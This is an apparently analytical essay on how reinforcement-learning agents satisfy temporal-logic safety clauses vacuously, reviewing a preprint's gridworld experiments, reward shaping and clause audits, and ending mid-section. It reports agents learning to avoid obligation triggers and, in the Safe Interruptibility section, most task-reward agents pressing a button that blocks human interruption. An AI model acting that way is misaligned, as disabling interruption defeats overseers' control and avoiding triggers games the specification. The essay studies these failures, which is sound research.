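Many learning algorithms discount future reward, multiplying it by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay. A reward of 1 for success is then worth 0.923 after 8 steps and 0.886 after 12. If meeting an obligation adds four steps, the agent earns more by never triggering it.

The agent will even give up some reliability to save those steps. A route around the trigger that takes 8 steps and fails 3% of the time is worth 0.97 × 0.923, or about 0.895, which is more than a 12-step route that always succeeds. The two routes are worth the same when the shorter one fails about 3.9% of the time.

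Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe a starker case for tasks that never end. One action always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. Another leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.6, their formula gives the safe action a value of about 50 and the risky one a value of 60, although the risky one satisfies the specification only 60% of the time.

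Eventual discounting applies the discount only when the agent is in an accepting state, so the time between visits doesn't reduce the return. Jackermeier and Abate extend the method to training on many formulas at once. Eventual discounting removes the penalty for a longer route, but it doesn't add a reward for meeting an obligation. An 8-step route around a trigger and a 12-step route through it become equally good, so the learner can settle on either.

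One reason to discount is to guarantee that a learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy from a bounded number of samples. Alur, Bastani and colleagues explain in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that no algorithm can guarantee this for ordinary LTL without further information about the transition probabilities, because a tiny change in one of them can change which policy best satisfies a formula. They study a version of the logic that restores the guarantee by discounting the temporal operators themselves, so F *p* is worth $\lambda^n$ if *p* first holds at step $n$.

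Under these definitions, a delay lowers the value of a response clause even when the whole route is no longer. Suppose the agent steps on *act* at step $i$ and reaches *reset* $d$ steps later. The clause G(*act* → F *reset*) is then worth

$$1 - \lambda^i\,(1 - \lambda^d),$$

compared with 1 if the agent never steps on *act*. With λ = 0.99, *act* at step 2 and *reset* at step 6, that comes to 0.961. The full FrozenLake specification hides this difference, because the value of a conjunction is that of its lowest part. F *goal* is worth only 0.923 on either eight-move path, so both paths score 0.923 overall.

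### When distance from the trigger earns reward

Some methods replace the verdict of true or false with a number that measures how comfortably a run satisfies the formula. Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use this number as the reward for robot tasks. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. The condition $f(s) < c$ scores $c - f(s)$, "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. An implication has the score

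$$\rho(a \rightarrow b) = \max(-\rho(a),\, \rho(b)).$$

An agent can therefore raise its reward by moving further from the trigger, even if it already satisfies the rule. For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle that exceeds 10 km/h must later pass within 2 metres of an inspection station. For a vehicle with speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the station, the clause scores the lowest value over time of

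$$\max\big(10 - v,\; \text{the highest later value of } 2 - d\big).$$

The table compares four vehicles that drive at 4 km/h except perhaps for one faster moment, with any visit to the station coming afterwards.

| Highest speed | Closest later approach to the station | Score of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 30 m | −2 |
| 12 km/h | 1 m | 1 |
| 9 km/h | 30 m | 1 |
| 4 km/h | 30 m | 6 |

The vehicle in the first row breaks the rule. It could gain a point for each km/h it cuts from its top speed, but it gains nothing by driving closer to the station until it is within 4 metres. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps would therefore train it to slow down. Even a perfect inspection, at a distance of zero, scores only 2, while a vehicle that never exceeds 4 km/h scores 6.

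The units affect this comparison. If speed is measured in metres per second, staying 6 km/h below the threshold scores 1.67, less than the 2 points for a perfect inspection. Li and colleagues warn that their reward may be sensitive to such scaling, and normalise the parts of the formula by hand.

Other clauses can remove the incentive. A conjunction's score is the lowest score among its parts, so a higher score on the speed clause doesn't raise the overall score if the delivery clause scores lower. Another clause can also require the triggering event. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to open its gripper after reaching a toaster slot, and another clause required it to reach the slot. The robot therefore couldn't avoid the obligation to open its gripper, and it succeeded in all ten trials.

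Researchers still use rewards of this kind. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) applies them to LTLf formulas because agents learn faster from frequent feedback than from a single reward at the end. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on one traffic rule at a time and uses that rule's score as a reward. Because only one rule is scored, no other rule's lower score can cancel the gain from moving away from the trigger. The method also rewards progress towards the destination, which should at least discourage a car from avoiding triggers by standing still.

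### Fifty training runs per reward on the frozen lake

Bacchiani's frozen-lake experiment tests whether the type of reward affects vacuity even when the two paths are equally good. Training used no discount, both paths take eight moves, and the labels are either true or false, so neither discounting nor distance from the trigger can explain the result.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of the three rewards, changing only the random seed within each group. The agents used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.4. Their rate of random actions fell steadily from 30% at the start of training to 2% at the end. Training stopped when an agent's Q-table matched the exact optimum to within a millionth or the run reached its episode limit.

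To make the comparison fair, Bacchiani compares each policy only with learned policies that perform about equally well. Two policies match if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their task returns by at most 5% of the range of returns. The matched-reference excess is a policy's own vacuity minus the average among its matches:

$$G_\psi^{\text{ref}}(\pi) = V_\psi(\pi) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi' \in B,\; \pi' \ne \pi} V_\psi(\pi'),$$

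where $B$ is the set of matching policies. The average leaves out the policy under test because including it would shrink the difference. If two matching policies score 1 and 0, their excesses are +1 and −1, but including each policy in its own average would give +0.5 and −0.5.

The matched-reference excess compares a policy with other learned policies, whereas the excess over the environmental floor compares it with the best any policy could do. If every learned policy avoids a trigger it could have met, each has a matched-reference excess of 0 but an excess over the floor of 1.

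Bacchiani publishes the mean excess for each reward. The counts in the last column of the table are reconstructed from those means and are not published figures.

| Training reward | Mean excess for *reset* | 95% interval | Vacuous policies (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Task reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 (57%) |
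| Acceptance-distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

One policy trained on the task reward has no vacuity score because it never satisfies the specification. The reconstruction assumes that the other 149 all match each other and that each scores either 0 or 1, as a policy with a single possible trace must. If 96 of them are vacuous, each vacuous policy has an excess of 1 − 95/148, about +0.358, and each policy that exercises *reset* has an excess of 0 − 96/148, about −0.649. For sparse acceptance, 44 vacuous policies and 6 that exercise *reset* give an average of +0.237. The other two counts reproduce the published means in the same way, and Bacchiani separately reports that 44 of the 50 sparse-acceptance policies have a positive excess.

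When every policy matches every other, the excesses across the pool add up to zero, so if one reward produces many vacuous policies, the average for the others has to be negative. Bacchiani interprets the negative mean for shaping as a tendency to make the reset clause more relevant to behaviour than in comparable policies. That is true relative to this pool, in which a third of the policies came from sparse acceptance. The counts give only weak evidence of a difference between shaping and the task reward alone, with 48% and 57% of policies vacuous respectively (95% Clopper-Pearson intervals of about 34–63% and 42–71%). The interval for sparse acceptance, about 76–96%, lies above both.

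Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards 10 times larger and 10 times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, an algorithm that updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next. The preprint cites these reruns as evidence that the result doesn't depend on one seed or one reward scale, but it gives no figures for them. The change of scale may also be a weak check, because if the table of estimates starts at zero, multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every estimate by 10 and leaves the agent's choices the same.

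### Possible causes of the difference

The preprint measures the difference but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that chance early in training decides between equally good paths. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values no matter how the agent explores, as long as it tries every action often enough. But on the frozen lake the two paths have the same correct value, so convergence doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

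Small differences in how often the agent has practised each path could decide which one it prefers. Suppose acceptance earns a reward of 1, the estimates start at zero, and the next step on each path already has a value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, an action's estimate after $n$ updates is $1 - 0.6^n$. After 28 updates it is within a millionth of 1, but an action with 30 updates still ranks slightly higher. An agent that usually takes the highest-ranked action will keep practising the path that succeeded first and ranking it above the other.

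With sparse acceptance, that path would more often go around *act*, because an agent that crosses *act* earns nothing until it also finds *reset*. With the task reward, a route through *act* doesn't have this early disadvantage, because it earns the full reward even without *reset*. This explanation fits the reconstructed 88% and 57%, but others might too.

Shaping could change which path the agent favors early in training. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied shaping rewards that equal the change in a state's assigned score, or potential. Bacchiani's acceptance-distance shaping has this form. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with such a reward makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by each state's potential. Given the same experiences, the two agents also choose their next action with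 the same probabilities. This holds for the exploration method Bacchiani used, which takes the best-ranked action except for occasional random ones.

Shaping can be understood as a different set of starting estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that starting estimates strongly affected how quickly agents learned on a 25-by-25 grid, even when the potential was the exact optimal value of each state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar conclusion, that learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are relative to the potential. Neither paper tests whether starting estimates affect the choice between equally good paths.

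The theory also doesn't predict which path shaping should favour. If stepping on *act* moves the agent further from acceptance, shaping penalises that step and later rewards the visit to *reset* that undoes it. The penalty discourages the path through *act*, while the reward helps the agent learn to complete it. The two cancel over the whole path, but the agent receives the penalty first.

To test the early-luck hypothesis directly, one could let each trained agent choose at random among actions whose estimates differ by less than a millionth, as long as the resulting path still satisfies the specification. If the gap between the rewards disappeared, it would have come from tie-breaking. One could also train agents on sparse acceptance with various starting estimates and see whether the share that avoids *act* changes.

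### OfficeWorld: two orders, no effect of the reward

In OfficeWorld, the agent has to collect coffee and mail, deliver both to an office, and keep off the decorations. The specification allows either order:

$$\big(\mathsf{F}(c \land \mathsf{F}(m \land \mathsf{F}\,o)) \;\lor\; \mathsf{F}(m \land \mathsf{F}(c \land \mathsf{F}\,o))\big) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{decoration},$$

where $c$, $m$ and $o$ mark the coffee, mail and office events. An agent that collects coffee first satisfies the left branch and leaves the right branch idle. Bacchiani trained agents on this symmetric task with the same three rewards and 50 seeds each. Every policy satisfied the specification with probability 1 and earned the same return. Each branch was idle in roughly half of the runs, and the confidence intervals for the mean excess included zero for every reward.

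The preprint reports 300 policies, which is three rewards times 50 seeds times two branches. This appears to mean that Bacchiani trained 150 policies and scored each one twice, once per branch. If so, the 300 scores would automatically split equally, because a policy that uses one order leaves the other idle. The split would be equal even if every agent trained with one reward collected coffee first. The rewards therefore have to be compared on one branch at a time. With 50 runs per reward, that comparison could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points, but it would probably detect one as large as the 31-point gap between sparse acceptance and the task reward on the frozen lake.

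The two results are compatible. In OfficeWorld, both orders require the same three events, so neither saves work. On the frozen lake, avoiding *act* removes an obligation. If sparse acceptance favours whatever an exploring agent completes most easily, it should produce a preference for avoiding *act* on the lake and little or no preference between the two orders in OfficeWorld. But the tasks also differ in their maps and formulas, and two tasks aren't enough to tell which difference matters.

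These are the only two tasks on which Bacchiani reports successful policies that differ in whether they exercise the tested clause. The gap on the frozen lake is too large to attribute to the choice of seeds, but it doesn't establish that sparse acceptance generally leads to avoidance. All 150 agents learned on one map with one formula, so more seeds would only make the estimate for that map more precise. Testing whether the effect is general would require moving *act* and *reset*, varying the number of equally short routes, and trying other obligations. Bacchiani likewise warns against treating the results as a universal ranking of rewards.

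Based on the arithmetic above, the effect could be stronger in ordinary practice, where obligations usually take extra time and learning algorithms usually discount future rewards, but these experiments don't test that prediction. Knowing the training reward also isn't enough to tell whether a particular policy exercises a clause. By the reconstructed counts, 6 of the 50 agents trained on sparse acceptance exercised *reset*, and 24 of the 50 trained with shaping didn't.

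## Telling whether the clause adds anything to the task reward

A policy can exercise a clause in every episode even though the clause had no effect on what the policy learned, as with the courier who would have collected each parcel first even without a written rule. A vacuity score can't detect this because it measures only the policy's own episodes. Detecting it requires comparing the policy's behaviour with the behaviour that the task reward produces without the clause.

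### Redundancy and the price of a clause

A clause is weakly redundant given a task reward if at least one policy with the highest possible return satisfies it, and strongly redundant if every such policy does. The courier's rule is strongly redundant because arriving empty-handed earns no fee.

The reset rule on the frozen lake appears to be only weakly redundant. Bacchiani reports the same task return for all the learned policies, yet one of the 50 trained on the task reward violates the specification. If that return is the maximum, some path earns it while violating the specification, presumably by crossing *act* and going to the goal without visiting *reset*. The other 49 policies complied, although the task reward did not require them to.

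In a small environment, a program can check for both kinds of redundancy. It first calculates the highest return still achievable from each state at each step and deletes every action that falls short of it. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions earns the maximum return. The program then runs the backward calculation of satisfaction probability twice with those actions, once to find the highest probability of satisfying the clause and once to find the lowest. The clause is weakly redundant if the highest probability is 1, and strongly redundant if the lowest is also 1. Bacchiani doesn't report this calculation, but the audit already computes the exact optimal values required for it.

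If a clause isn't redundant, obeying it costs some return. Let $\chi$ stand for the specification's other clauses, and let $J^*(\chi)$ be the highest return of any policy that satisfies $\chi$ with probability at least η. The price of a clause $c$ is

$$\text{price}(c) = J^*(\chi) - J^*(\chi \land c).$$

Adding a clause can never raise the best achievable return, because it can only reduce the set of acceptable policies. If η is 1 and the clause leaves the best return unchanged, some policy that is best without the clause also satisfies it. The linear program for the environmental floor can compute the best return with and without the clause if it maximises the return and keeps the satisfaction probability as a constraint.

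A reviewer can't find the total task reward lost to a set of clauses by adding up the loss from each one. If two clauses forbid the same thing, removing either one alone doesn't raise the reward, because the other still applies. The reward rises only when the reviewer removes both.

### What a multiplier shows

Some training methods estimate something close to a price as a by-product. They maximise the return while keeping an expected cost $J_C$, such as the probability of breaking a clause, below a limit $d$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving this problem:

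$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this method converges to the constrained optimum given unlimited data. At that optimum, the multiplier is the rate at which the best return would rise as the limit is loosened slightly.

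The multiplier can be very different from the task reward the agent gives up to satisfy the clause. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies agents that must satisfy one long-run requirement, the objective, as often as possible while satisfying another, the constraint, with a minimum probability. In one example, the agent first chooses between two actions. Action *a* leads with probability 0.75 to a region where the agent can meet both requirements, and otherwise to a dead end. Action *b* leads to a region where the agent meets only the constraint, and from there it can move to a region where it meets only the objective.

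Without the constraint, the agent takes *b*, moves on, and meets the objective every time. If the constraint must hold with probability 0.9, the best it can do is take *a* in 40% of episodes and take *b* and stay put in the other 60%. It then meets the objective with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, so the constraint's price is 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.89 would let the agent take *a* in 44% of episodes and meet the objective with probability 0.33. The gain is three times the concession, so the multiplier is 3. (The price and multiplier are calculated here from the published example.)

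The best policy in this example is a mixture, in which the agent picks one of two fixed policies at the start of each episode. Wagner and colleagues prove that an optimal mixture of two policies exists whenever the constraint is achievable. With a multiplier of exactly 3, always taking *a* and always taking *b* score the same. If the multiplier rises slightly above 3, *b* scores higher, and if it falls slightly below, *a* does. A learner that holds only one policy at a time may therefore switch back and forth, and the last multiplier in its log depends partly on when training stopped.

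At the exact optimum, a multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit would not raise the return, so the clause is weakly redundant. This doesn't prove that the clause is useless, because other policies with the same return may break it, and the learner might have settled on one of them if it had never faced a penalty. A multiplier can also reach zero because the limit is too loose, or because the policy avoids the trigger and so never incurs a cost.

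The cost may also fail to measure violations of the clause. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned violations of LTL rules into costs and compared their method with several others, including PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner. In an environment where a robot moves between coloured zones, PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward and ended with a multiplier of 0.00, although its LTL violations added up to a cost of 56.98. Zhang and colleagues explain that PPO-Lagrangian has no memory of the temporal rules. Its multiplier was probably responding to a different cost, since a violation cost that large should have raised it.

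In the same paper's driving experiments, the version with the looser cost limit also ended with a multiplier of 0.00, and it completed 23.6% of the route on average. Completion fell to 0.9% when Zhang and colleagues removed the rule against collisions, 3.2% when they removed the rule against leaving the track, and 2.4% when they removed the rule against crossing lanes. The experiment doesn't settle whether any single rule mattered despite the multiplier of zero, because the drops may come from other settings. Each figure averages only three training runs, and runs that changed only the cost limit or the multiplier's learning rate completed between 2.0% and 9.9%. Removing the collision rule also didn't increase the collision rate (0.159, compared with 0.170 with all the rules).

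Other methods fix the multiplier in advance. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, look for the highest return among the policies most likely to satisfy a formula. They add λ times a satisfaction score to the return, and prove that the formula takes priority if

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where the rewards per step lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the smallest loss in satisfaction score from choosing a policy outside the best set. The numerator divided by $1-\gamma$ is the most that an agent could gain by ignoring the formula. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. The bound covers the worst case, so a multiplier of that size is no guide to what the formula costs.

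In practice ε is usually unknown, so Shah and colleagues tune λ by trial. In one of their environments, an agent collects bonuses while repeatedly visiting three coloured regions. The results there give a rough estimate of how much reward is lost by following the whole formula. With λ = 100, the agent never completed the task and collected a reward of 62.7. With λ = 300, it completed the task about twice per run and collected 37.2, a difference of about 25. But a different learner that ignored the formula collected 103.4, and the best learner that followed it collected 45.3, a difference of about 58. The 103.4 figure has a standard deviation of 76.6, so neither estimate is reliable.

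Another of their comparisons shows why measuring the reward lost to compliance requires optimising the compliant agent's reward too. An agent trained on the formula alone collected 27.4, compared with 45.3 for one trained on both the formula and the reward. A reviewer who used the first agent to represent compliance would overstate the loss by about 18.

### Prices in the gridworlds

The table below shows the estimated task reward lost by satisfying the clause, alongside the behaviour of policies that Bacchiani trained on the task reward alone. The estimates in the last three rows are calculated from returns in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, and the zeros in the first two rows follow from Bacchiani's descriptions of the maps.

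| Environment and clause | Estimated price | Policies trained on the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake: visit *reset* after *act* | 0 | 49 of 50 satisfy the specification |
| OfficeWorld: avoid decorations | 0 | all avoid them |
| Whisky-and-Gold: avoid the whisky | 0 | 27 of 50 reliably satisfy the specification |
| Absent Supervisor: avoid the punishment tile when unsupervised | 3 | none reliably satisfies the specification |
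| Safe Interruptibility: leave the button alone | at least 17 | 47 of 50 press it |

In OfficeWorld, an agent can avoid the decorations without losing any task reward. Every learner did so, including those whose reward made no reference to decorations. The replacement test couldn't have revealed this redundancy, since it counts a bare prohibition as exercised in every successful episode. The redundancy is strong only if no equally good route crosses a decoration, and Bacchiani doesn't report whether one does. If one does, an agent trained with a different random seed might take it.

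Safe Interruptibility is a gridworld in which the agent may have to cross a tile that freezes it in half of all episodes. The freeze represents a human interrupting the agent, which the agent can prevent by pressing a button off the direct route. The specification is F *goal* ∧ G ¬*button_pressed*. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, an agent that presses the button reaches the goal in 12 steps and earns 38, while one that doesn't press it takes 8 steps and earns 42 if it isn't frozen.

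A frozen agent never reaches the goal and earns zero or negative reward, so an agent that leaves the button alone averages at most 21. With η set to 0.5, the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve here, the clause therefore lowers the best achievable average task reward by at least 38 − 21 = 17. The training results are consistent with this estimate. Of the 50 policies trained on the task reward, 47 pressed the button and never satisfied the specification, while all 100 trained with a specification-based reward left it alone and satisfied the specification half the time.

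The three remaining task-reward policies had probably not finished learning, since by the arithmetic above a policy that leaves the button alone earns far less than the maximum. More training would probably make them press the button too, so they aren't evidence that the task reward permits compliance.

In Whisky-and-Gold, the agent must reach the gold, and the direct path crosses a square with whisky. After the agent drinks it, a random action replaces the agent's chosen one 90% of the time (*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, 2021). The detour around the whisky earns 44, and the direct path earns about 1 on average. The clause G ¬*whisky* is therefore strongly redundant, and Bacchiani confirms that the exact optimum for the task reward avoids the whisky.

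Even so, only 27 of the 50 policies trained on the task reward satisfied the specification with probability 1 (95% Clopper-Pearson interval, 39–68%). All 50 did with sparse acceptance, as did all 50 with acceptance-distance shaping. A larger episode budget fixed the task-reward runs, so Bacchiani classes the result as a difference in sample efficiency and stability. A reviewer who calculated only the task reward lost by enforcing the clause would have concluded that it could be dropped, even though nearly half of the agents trained without it at the standard budget were unreliable.

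A likely reason is that an agent that drinks the whisky sometimes staggers to the gold anyway and earns the task reward. Under sparse acceptance, such an episode earns nothing. But sparse acceptance replaces the whole task reward instead of adding a clause to it, so other differences between the two rewards could also explain the result.

A clause that is redundant on one map may not be redundant on another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* uses a smaller grid, where wandering at random loses less reward, and biases the random actions away from the goal to compensate. Without this correction, the direct path might have become good enough to change how much reward the agent loses by satisfying the clause.

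*AI Safety Gridworlds* makes a related distinction between robustness problems and specification problems. Each environment has a hidden performance function that measures the behaviour its designers wanted. The task is a robustness problem if this function matches the visible reward, and a specification problem if it doesn't. In a robustness problem, the difficulty is learning the best policy, so adding a clause that describes the wanted behaviour should not lower the highest task reward a policy can earn. In a specification problem, the clause will usually lower it, and the agent violates the clause more often as it gets better at earning the visible reward.

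### Removing a clause and retraining

To test whether G ¬*whisky* helped, we can remove it and train again. One group of agents earns a reward for satisfying F *goal* ∧ G ¬*whisky* and another for satisfying F *goal*, with everything else the same. In general, the second group trains on a weakened formula, which replaces the tested part with true or false, whichever makes the formula easier to satisfy. Bacchiani proves that this experiment can be hard to interpret, because both groups may be able to reach the same optimal policy.

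The proof starts by showing that acceptance-distance shaping has the same optimal policies as sparse acceptance. Let $R$ be the reward for an accepted episode. At every step, shaping adds the change in the state's potential $\Phi(t,s_t)$, where $s_t$ includes the monitor's state. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\Phi(t+1,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(t,s_t)\big) = \Phi(H,s_H) - \Phi(0,s_0).$$

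The final potential is $a$ if the monitor accepts the episode and a lower value $b$ if it rejects it. The expected return is therefore

$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = \big(b - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(0,s_0)]\big) + (R + a - b)\,P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi).$$

The first bracket doesn't depend on the policy, because the environment sets the starting state, and the second bracket is positive. A policy therefore maximises the shaped return exactly when it maximises the satisfaction probability, as it would with a sparse reward for acceptance.

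The argument requires all rejected episodes to end with the same potential. Suppose a near miss ended with a potential of −1, a wide miss with −5, and an accepted episode with 0, and let $R = 1$. Leaving out the starting term, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise misses widely would average 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. A policy that succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise just misses would average 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The shaped reward would then favour the policy that satisfies the specification less often. Bacchiani therefore limits the result to the shaping used in the preprint.

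The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that every trace satisfying a formula $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$, and that some policy satisfies $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$ with probability 1. The same policy then satisfies $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$ with probability 1. No policy can do better on either formula, so this policy is optimal for sparse acceptance under both and, by the previous result, for shaping under both.

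The two objectives share at least one optimal policy, but their sets of optimal policies can differ. For the reset rule on the frozen lake, replacing *reset* with true removes the whole clause and leaves F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole*. Three kinds of safe path to the goal are relevant.

| Path to the goal | With the reset clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes around *act* | accepted | accepted |
| Crosses *act*, then visits *reset* | accepted | accepted |
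| Crosses *act*, skips *reset* | rejected | accepted |

If agents in both groups go around *act*, the experiment shows no difference, although the clause would have made the third path worthless. If the groups divide differently between the first two paths, the difference may depend on how the learning algorithm chooses between equally good options, like the gap between reward types on the same map. Bacchiani's warning applies to both results.

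It applies less well to the third path. Suppose many agents trained without the clause skip *reset* after crossing *act*, and none trained with it do. Ties can't explain why the second group complied, because those agents lose the whole reward if they skip *reset*. Ties do help explain how often the first group takes the third path, so the exact size of the difference is specific to this learner and map. The comparison still shows that the clause excluded something these agents would otherwise have done.

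### When no policy satisfies the formula with certainty

The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1. Without this assumption, the two objectives may share no optimal policy. Safe Interruptibility is a natural example. Its full specification is F *goal* ∧ G ¬*button_pressed*, and removing the prohibition leaves F *goal*.

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the full specification | Probability of satisfying F *goal* |
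|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presses the button | 0 | 1 |

The best policy for F *goal* presses the button, but the best policy for the full specification never does. An agent that presses it in only some episodes still does worse on the full specification than one that never presses it. So if agents trained on F *goal* pressed the button and agents trained on the full specification didn't, the difference would come from the clause, not from ties between equally good policies. Bacchiani doesn't report training agents on F *goal* here.

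Even when the assumption fails, the same policies can be optimal for both objectives. This would happen if the button were out of reach, for example, since agents would then succeed half the time under either objective. A reviewer therefore has to compare the optimal policies directly. In a small environment, the backward calculation described earlier can do this.

### An audit of 173 published specifications

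Before applying the theorem, Bacchiani checks each weakened formula for simpler faults. The formula may reduce to a constant. For example, replacing *goal* with true in F *goal* makes the formula always true, so every episode earns the reward. A weakened formula may also be equivalent to the original in the given environment, meaning that no possible episode satisfies one and violates the other. Or it may match the formula produced by weakening a different occurrence, which Bacchiani calls a collision.

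To find out how common these problems are, Bacchiani audited 149 formulas published with DeepLTL and 24 tasks published with reward machines, which are small state machines that pay rewards as an agent progresses through a task. The audit trained no agents. It found:

| Result | Occurrences | Share of 4,526 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for collision | 3,482 | 77% |
| Flagged as root-necessary | 1,297 | 29% |
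| Passed every check | 631 | 14% |

The first two groups overlap. Since 631 occurrences passed, 3,895 received at least one flag. The two groups add up to 4,779, so at least 884 occurrences received both flags.

All 631 occurrences that passed every check must come from the 24 reward-machine tasks, because Bacchiani reports that none in the three DeepLTL formula files did. At least 86% of the specifications therefore have no occurrence that passed. The overall figure of 14% describes neither collection well, and a different selection of published tasks could have given a very different figure.

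A collision is also a milder problem than Bacchiani's word for the whole category, "hazard", suggests. In G(*act* → F *reset*), replacing *act* with false and replacing *reset* with true both remove the clause. Retraining without the clause can't show which label mattered, but it can still test the clause as a whole, which is often enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether a requirement had any effect. Counting each distinct weakened formula once would better show how many clauses a researcher could test this way.

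The screen also rejected every weakened formula in the preprint's benchmarks as either a collision or an equivalence. It did so even in Safe Interruptibility, where removing the button clause would make a sound experiment, probably because the audit treats compound parts as separate occurrences. Replacing *button_pressed* with false, ¬*button_pressed* with true, or the entire clause with true leaves F *goal* each time, so all three collide. Bacchiani describes the rejections as what the theorem predicts for deterministic environments and satisfiable specifications, but the theorem concerns shared optimal policies and does not apply to collisions between formulas.

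Passing the screen isn't sufficient either. If the environment is deterministic and some policy can satisfy the specification, the theorem applies to all 631 survivors too.

### Requiring or forbidding the activation square

Bacchiani ran a control experiment on the frozen lake to show that training influence is measurable at all. It used two objectives that can't share an optimal policy. One required the agent to visit *act*, and the other forbade it. An agent can satisfy either objective with certainty, and both allow the same task return. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each objective with sparse acceptance, and every agent learned to satisfy its own.

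The comparison uses each policy's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state. The squared maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity of policies within each group with their similarity across groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the occupancies of two policies from the first group, $y$ and $y'$ come from the second, and $k$ is a function that scores similarity. If the groups behave alike, the result is close to zero. Bacchiani found a value of 0.618, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences that could arise from random seeds alone (p = 0.0005).

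In the control, the objective required agents to cross *act*, and all 50 did. Most agents trained with sparse acceptance on the original specification went around it. The control shows that the measurement works and that sparse acceptance can direct agents to a particular path.

However, a large difference was inevitable once both groups had learned their objectives, because one group always visits *act* and the other never does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how small an effect the method could detect. It also doesn't test the reset clause, since the two objectives differ in whether the agent must cross *act*.

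A closer control would require *act* in both groups, then require a later visit to *reset* in one and forbid it in the other. If both groups learned their objectives, this would show that training can produce either response to the trigger. It wouldn't show whether the reset clause influenced agents trained on the original specification, which can avoid *act* altogether. To find out, one would train many agents with and without the clause and count how many in each group cross *act* and skip *reset*. The result would be specific to the learning algorithm, exploration schedule and starting estimates used.

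## Counting triggers and building tests that force them

Without training anything new, a reviewer can count how often a single finished policy crosses *act* and then skips *reset*. Two numbers summarise the count. The trigger rate is the share of episodes in which a clause's trigger occurs at least once. Compliance once triggered is the share of those episodes in which the policy meets the clause's requirement.

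Both numbers describe only the reset clause. An agent that crosses *act*, visits *reset* and then falls into a hole has complied with that clause, even though the episode violates the specification.

### What a satisfaction probability of 0.99 can hide

The table compares four hypothetical policies under a rule of the form "whenever *a* happens, *b* must follow". It assumes that every other clause always holds.

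| Trigger rate | Compliance once triggered | Satisfaction probability | Conditional vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The second policy breaks the rule every time the rule applies, yet 99% of its episodes satisfy the specification. Its conditional vacuity is 1 because, as in Absent Supervisor, the calculation excludes episodes that break the rule. The fourth policy has the same satisfaction probability, but it meets the trigger in half of its episodes and nearly always complies.

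If a publication gives the satisfaction probability $P$ and the conditional vacuity $V$ of the required response, a reader can work out the other two numbers, as long as the other clauses always hold:

$$\text{trigger rate} = 1 - VP, \qquad \text{compliance} = \frac{P(1-V)}{1-VP}.$$

For the fourth policy, $VP$ is 0.5, so the trigger rate is 0.5 and compliance is 0.49/0.5 = 0.98. The formula needs precise inputs when triggers are rare. Rounding the third policy's vacuity from 0.99 up to 1 would make its compliance 0/0, and a reader couldn't tell it from the first policy.

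### How many triggered episodes are enough

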